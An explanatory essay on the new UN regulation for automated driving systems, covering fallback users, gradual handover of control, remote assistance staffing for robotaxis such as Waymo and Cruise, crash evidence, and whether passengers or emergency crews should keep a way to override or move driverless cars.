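The rules distinguish two kinds of automated driving feature. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation by the car security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the first, ADSF-1, as needing a fallback user who takes over on request. The system must check that this user is ready and bring the car to a safe condition if they don't respond. The second, ADSF-2, needs no fallback user.

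Under Regulation 157, the driver's steering input normally overrides the automated system. The new rules treat manual intervention more cautiously. Inside Global Tech gives disabling the manual controls while the system is driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they can apply to vehicles without driver's controls.

There is still no agreement on what a passenger can demand. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the rules make clear that the system must respond to a user's request to deactivate it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They also warned that readers could misinterpret the present text as requiring an ADSF-2 car to start handing over control whenever anyone asks. Under their wording, the car would do so only if it judged the user available to drive.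 This condition matters because the user may be unfit to drive, like the toddler whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined alone in a self-driving car or, more likely, a drunk passenger on the way home.

The same group proposes changing the handover itself, which is a good response to evidence that a fast takeover can be a poor one. The car would give up control gradually as the person took it, and could take more back if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. It would count someone as ready only if they could physically reach the controls and had responded appropriately to the transfer. Their gaze could move between several relevant areas, such as the mirrors and windscreen, rather than staying on one. If the person had asked to drive but was not ready in time, the car could keep driving. These changes would give the software more control over when a human may overrule it, so if it wrongly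 assessed a driver as unfit, the error would be hard to correct.

Draft guidance for the rules addresses another weakness of earlier safety tests, the choice of participants. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission wants manufacturers to test their systems with people who resemble the car's likely users, and not only with engineers. Boeing, by contrast, relied on assumptions about pilots that its own engineers and test pilots had judged reasonable. The guidance creates no new obligations, however, and the forum is not due to adopt it until March 2027.

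Remote help is the largest omission. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to remote activities in the draft regulation and found that it defined only one of them, remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The working group has itself listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version does not address. In October 2026 the UK proposed sorting the terms into four categories:

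| Category | What the remote person does | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated feature until someone lifts the order | Nobody, once the car has stopped |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The system |
| Remote assistance | Provides information to the system | The system |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The remote person |

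The UK also asked how a car should behave when expected remote support does not arrive. A second phase of work will consider such matters, with drafts due by January 2029. In the meantime, companies and national regulators decide how many remote staff a fleet needs and how quickly they must answer. The UN rules barely begin to address remote supervision. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

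### What remote staff do for robotaxis

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have relied on remote staff from the start. Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed, told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars sent requests for remote help about once every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that the cars received help 2% to 4% of the time, and that many requests resolved themselves before a person looked at them because the cars sent them early, before it was clear they needed help. Cruise had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

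These figures are consistent with each other. If a car averages ten miles per hour in a city, a request every 4.5 miles is one every 27 minutes. If requests take up 3% of driving time, each would last just under 50 seconds. Twenty such cars would keep an assistant busy for about 36 minutes of every hour, which leaves some spare time but not enough to watch the cars without an open request.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, told Senator Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. If all the cars were driving at once, no more than 2.3% could have been receiving individual help at any moment. Waymo's cars therefore seem to need less help than Cruise's did, or to get it faster, though the company's figures do not include how often the cars send requests for help.

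The assistants mostly answer questions. A Waymo car that meets cones and a parked lorry might send a question about whether the lane is closed or which side to pass on. The assistant can suggest a path, but the car keeps control and can reject the suggestion. This is useful because people are still good at interpreting odd scenes, such as judging whether a man in an orange vest is directing traffic or waiting for a bus.

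Remote assistants can't prevent a sudden collision. If an assistant took two seconds to see a hazard and react, a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel about 28 metres first, even with no connection delay. The car has to avoid the crash by itself, and the assistant can help only with problems that don't need an immediate response.

Remote workers also make mistakes. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco entered a junction on a red light after a remote worker wrongly told it to proceed, and a moped rider braked and fell. A German-style duty to refuse dangerous manoeuvres might have prevented this, but only if the software had given its own reading of the light or the approaching moped priority over the worker's answer. The software had presumably requested help because its confidence was low.

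Remote help is also scarcest when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. A company can't plan for such an event with a staffing ratio based on an average day, because a single cause makes many cars ask for help together. A regulator could ask a company to show how its fleet would behave if no remote assistant answered for an hour.

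Markey (2026) found that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for remote assistants vary widely, and urged NHTSA to investigate. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on updating its guidance. The updated guidance will be voluntary and may include a chapter on remote assistance. Germany requires an engineer or a state-certified technician for this kind of work, while American federal law has no comparable requirement.

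### Whether to take the override away

The safety argument for removing a human's power to override is that people use it badly. They don't notice the car's rare errors in time, or they take control when it is driving correctly. A steering wheel that works during automated driving also lets a drunk or panicking passenger cause a crash that the car would have avoided.

A death in Tempe, Arizona, supports the first part of this. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to recognise that she was a pedestrian in its path. The safety driver had full power to brake but was looking at a phone. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its safety drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded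 guilty to endangerment in 2023, an outcome that Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes well.

Driverless cars have since built a good safety record. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless operation with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. The study covered too few miles to show much about deaths, because American drivers would on average have caused fewer than one over that distance.

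This is strong evidence that a car with nobody on board to override it can be safer than a human driver, but weaker evidence that an override would make such a car worse, since the study doesn't compare Waymo's cars with and without an attentive person at the wheel. Schwall and colleagues (2020) came closer to that comparison in an earlier Waymo study of 6.1 million miles, nearly all of them with trained safety drivers. The cars were in 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. For each time a driver had taken over, the researchers simulated what the car would have done otherwise, and found another 29 contacts.

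On those figures, the safety drivers prevented about 60% of the contacts that would have happened without them. Uber's driver in Tempe had the same formal power as these drivers, so selection, training and supervision evidently make a great difference. The simulation could not show how many contacts the drivers caused by intervening. The software has improved greatly since 2020, so a person has fewer errors to catch, and few companies would pay a trained driver to sit in every taxi. An untrained passenger using a phone is a much poorer substitute, and the case for disabling that passenger's steering wheel is strong.

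Removing every person who can act at the scene is harder to justify. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over to the kerb, which was supposed to be the safe response, and dragged her about 20 feet. Almost any human driver would have known somebody was under the car, but a remote assistant had only seconds to find out.

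By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. A firefighter who can get in and drive the car away doesn't need to wait for a remote assistant. When a police officer gives an instruction the system can't follow, the draft UN guidance allows the manufacturer to rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive.

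People at the scene cannot drive vehicles such as those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, because they have no steering wheel or pedals. They can at most stop the vehicle or ask a remote supervisor to move it. Regulators could let manufacturers leave out the steering wheel and still require a simple control that lets emergency crews move the vehicle at walking pace, which would give the person using it time to check the surroundings.
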